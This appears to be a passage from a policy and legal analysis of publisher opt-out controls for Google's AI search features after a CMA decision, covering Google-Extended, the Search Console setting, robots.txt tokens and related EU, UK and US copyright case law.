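Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026) reports that Google began testing a control on the day of the CMA's decision and had made it available to all websites worldwide by 31 August. Site owners can use this setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for them, to remove a site's links and content from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover, Google's news feed. The site keeps its ordinary listing. Google says the change generally takes a few days and is not a ranking signal elsewhere in Search (Google's *Search generative AI control*).

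This resembles "search=y, ai-use=n" in AIPREF's terms, but it applies to only one company. Because it is not in robots.txt, no other company can read it, and a site owner needs a Search Console account to set it.

Google's help page suggests that a site owner can register a directory such as example.com/business/ as a separate "property" and give it a different AI Overviews setting from the rest of the site. PPC Land's *Google gives site owners a toggle to exit AI Overviews* describes the control as working only for whole domains. Registering sections separately is clumsy for a newspaper with dozens of them and impractical for individual pages.

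The setting does not affect training. For that, Google directs owners to Google-Extended, which gives a publisher the following controls:

| Use by Google | How a site refuses it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | noindex tag |
| Grounding AI Overviews and AI Mode | Search Console control |
| Training the generative models behind them | Google-Extended |
| Grounding Gemini apps and Vertex AI | Google-Extended |
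| Training Gemini models | Google-Extended |

The third row is new. Eli Collins testified in 2025 that the opt-out did not apply to Google's search team. The CMA now expects Google not to train or fine-tune its search models on content withheld through Google-Extended, though Google need not remove anything it has already added. Since Google plans to treat the shared training token as a refusal of Google-Extended, a two-line group in robots.txt should eventually cover these models too.

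Publishers wanted separate controls for training and grounding both inside and outside Search. Google objected that publishers could then free-ride by accepting traffic from AI answers while refusing the training that makes those answers possible. The CMA did not require separate controls for products outside Search. But inside Search, a publisher can already accept the traffic and opt out of the training by refusing Google-Extended and leaving the Search Console setting unchanged.

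### Whether publishers can afford to opt out

Opting out of AI Overviews doesn't make the AI summary disappear. According to Google's help page, content from other sites will still be available and may look similar, so a newspaper that opts out may see a summary of its rivals' reporting above its own link. PPC Land cites a randomised experiment with 1,065 desktop users in which AI Overviews reduced clicks to publishers by 39.8%. A publisher that opts out alone can't recover those clicks, and it also loses the clicks it got from being cited.

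A site that opts out of Google's AI Overviews might also lose its place in Top Stories carousels. Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* reports tracking data showing these carousels inside AI Overviews on some US news searches. The CMA's ban on penalties covers search results outside the AI features, so it might not cover a carousel that Google moves inside them.

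Site owners also need figures to make the decision. On 1 September, Google's reports showed how often a site appeared in AI features but not how many people clicked. Under its guidance, the CMA has also expected clicks and click-through rates since 3 December, so Google would fall short if its reports left these out.

Other gaps are deliberate. Under the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, Google should not knowingly pay a third party to crawl a site that has opted out, but it may use open-source datasets that contain the site's pages if the pages were obtained legally. Many respondents called this a loophole. The CMA answered that anyone can use such datasets. That makes sense as competition policy, because Google gains no advantage over its rivals, but it does little for publishers that want their articles left out.

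The CMA also did not adopt the opt-in that several publishers had requested, nor did it set payment terms. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *KGI Comments on CMA Proposed Conduct Requirements for Google Search* (2026) argued before the decision that the CMA's proposals left the causes of Google's market power untouched. The CMA says it will work on further measures to ensure a fair exchange of value if they are needed. The European Commission has been investigating Google's use of online content for AI since December 2025.

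### Does a common standard help rightholders?

The European rulings show why a standard would help. Each publisher or photographer had refused in a way that seemed clear to a person, but then had trouble proving that a machine could have acted on the refusal. With an agreed format, the claimant would need to show only that the refusal was in place when the company made the copy. The Code of Practice would also apply, since its signatories promise to respect formats that standards bodies have adopted. Companies could no longer give the excuse that every site uses a different signal.

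The argument against a standard is that it makes silence easier to interpret as consent. In the EU, silence already allows mining, so a standard would change little except that companies would have less sympathy for owners who didn't use it. The danger is greater in the US. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a Nevada court found that an author had in effect licensed Google to show stored copies of his pages, because he knew that a simple tag would prevent it and chose not to use one. A New York judge refused to extend this idea in *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013). Meltwater, a news-monitoring company, argued that publishers who had not closed their sites in robots.txt had agreed to its copying, but the judge would not put the burden of preventing infringement on the copyright holder. An AI company could still rely on *Field* against a site that left out a well-known token.

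British publishers would have the most to lose from this reading. UK copyright law allows mining without permission only for non-commercial research, so a company that copies pages there to train a commercial model needs a licence whether or not the site has refused. If everyone treated the token as the normal way to refuse, publishers would in practice have to object to copying that now requires their permission.

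Rightholders also fear that one format will become the only valid one. If officials publish a list of approved protocols, courts may be tempted to reject everything else, including a photographer's metadata or a clear sentence in a site's terms. The Code of Practice guards against this by stating that its commitments don't affect the right to reserve works in any appropriate manner. The Commission could repeat that in its list and describe the listed formats as sufficient but not necessary. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI and copyright* called for such a list, arguing that it would give rightholders clarity and developers more certainty, and neither benefit requires the list to be exclusive.

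A narrow standard could harm even the owners who use it. If a publisher replaces a general reservation of text and data mining with "train-ai=n" because that is the line companies read, the publisher gives up its objection to all non-generative uses. Keeping both is safer, at least until a court decides how they interact.

Regulators must also decide how far to defer to a standard. Google told the CMA that page-level controls would be damaging if the industry later settled on something different, and the CMA agreed to reconsider that part of its requirement if another standard emerges. That standard might be AIPREF's category for AI use, once the group debating it, which includes Google, has finished it. The CMA should reconsider only once Google honours the replacement. Otherwise, publishers could lose a binding control and get only a non-binding preference in return.

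Cloudflare has written "ai-train=no" into the robots.txt files of millions of customers, many of whom may never have thought about it. The directive requires rightholders to reserve their rights expressly, and the Hamburg appeal court considered both who may declare a reservation and how. An AI company could therefore argue that a default the site owner never chose does not reserve any rights. A host could largely counter this argument by asking each customer to confirm the setting once and recording the answer.
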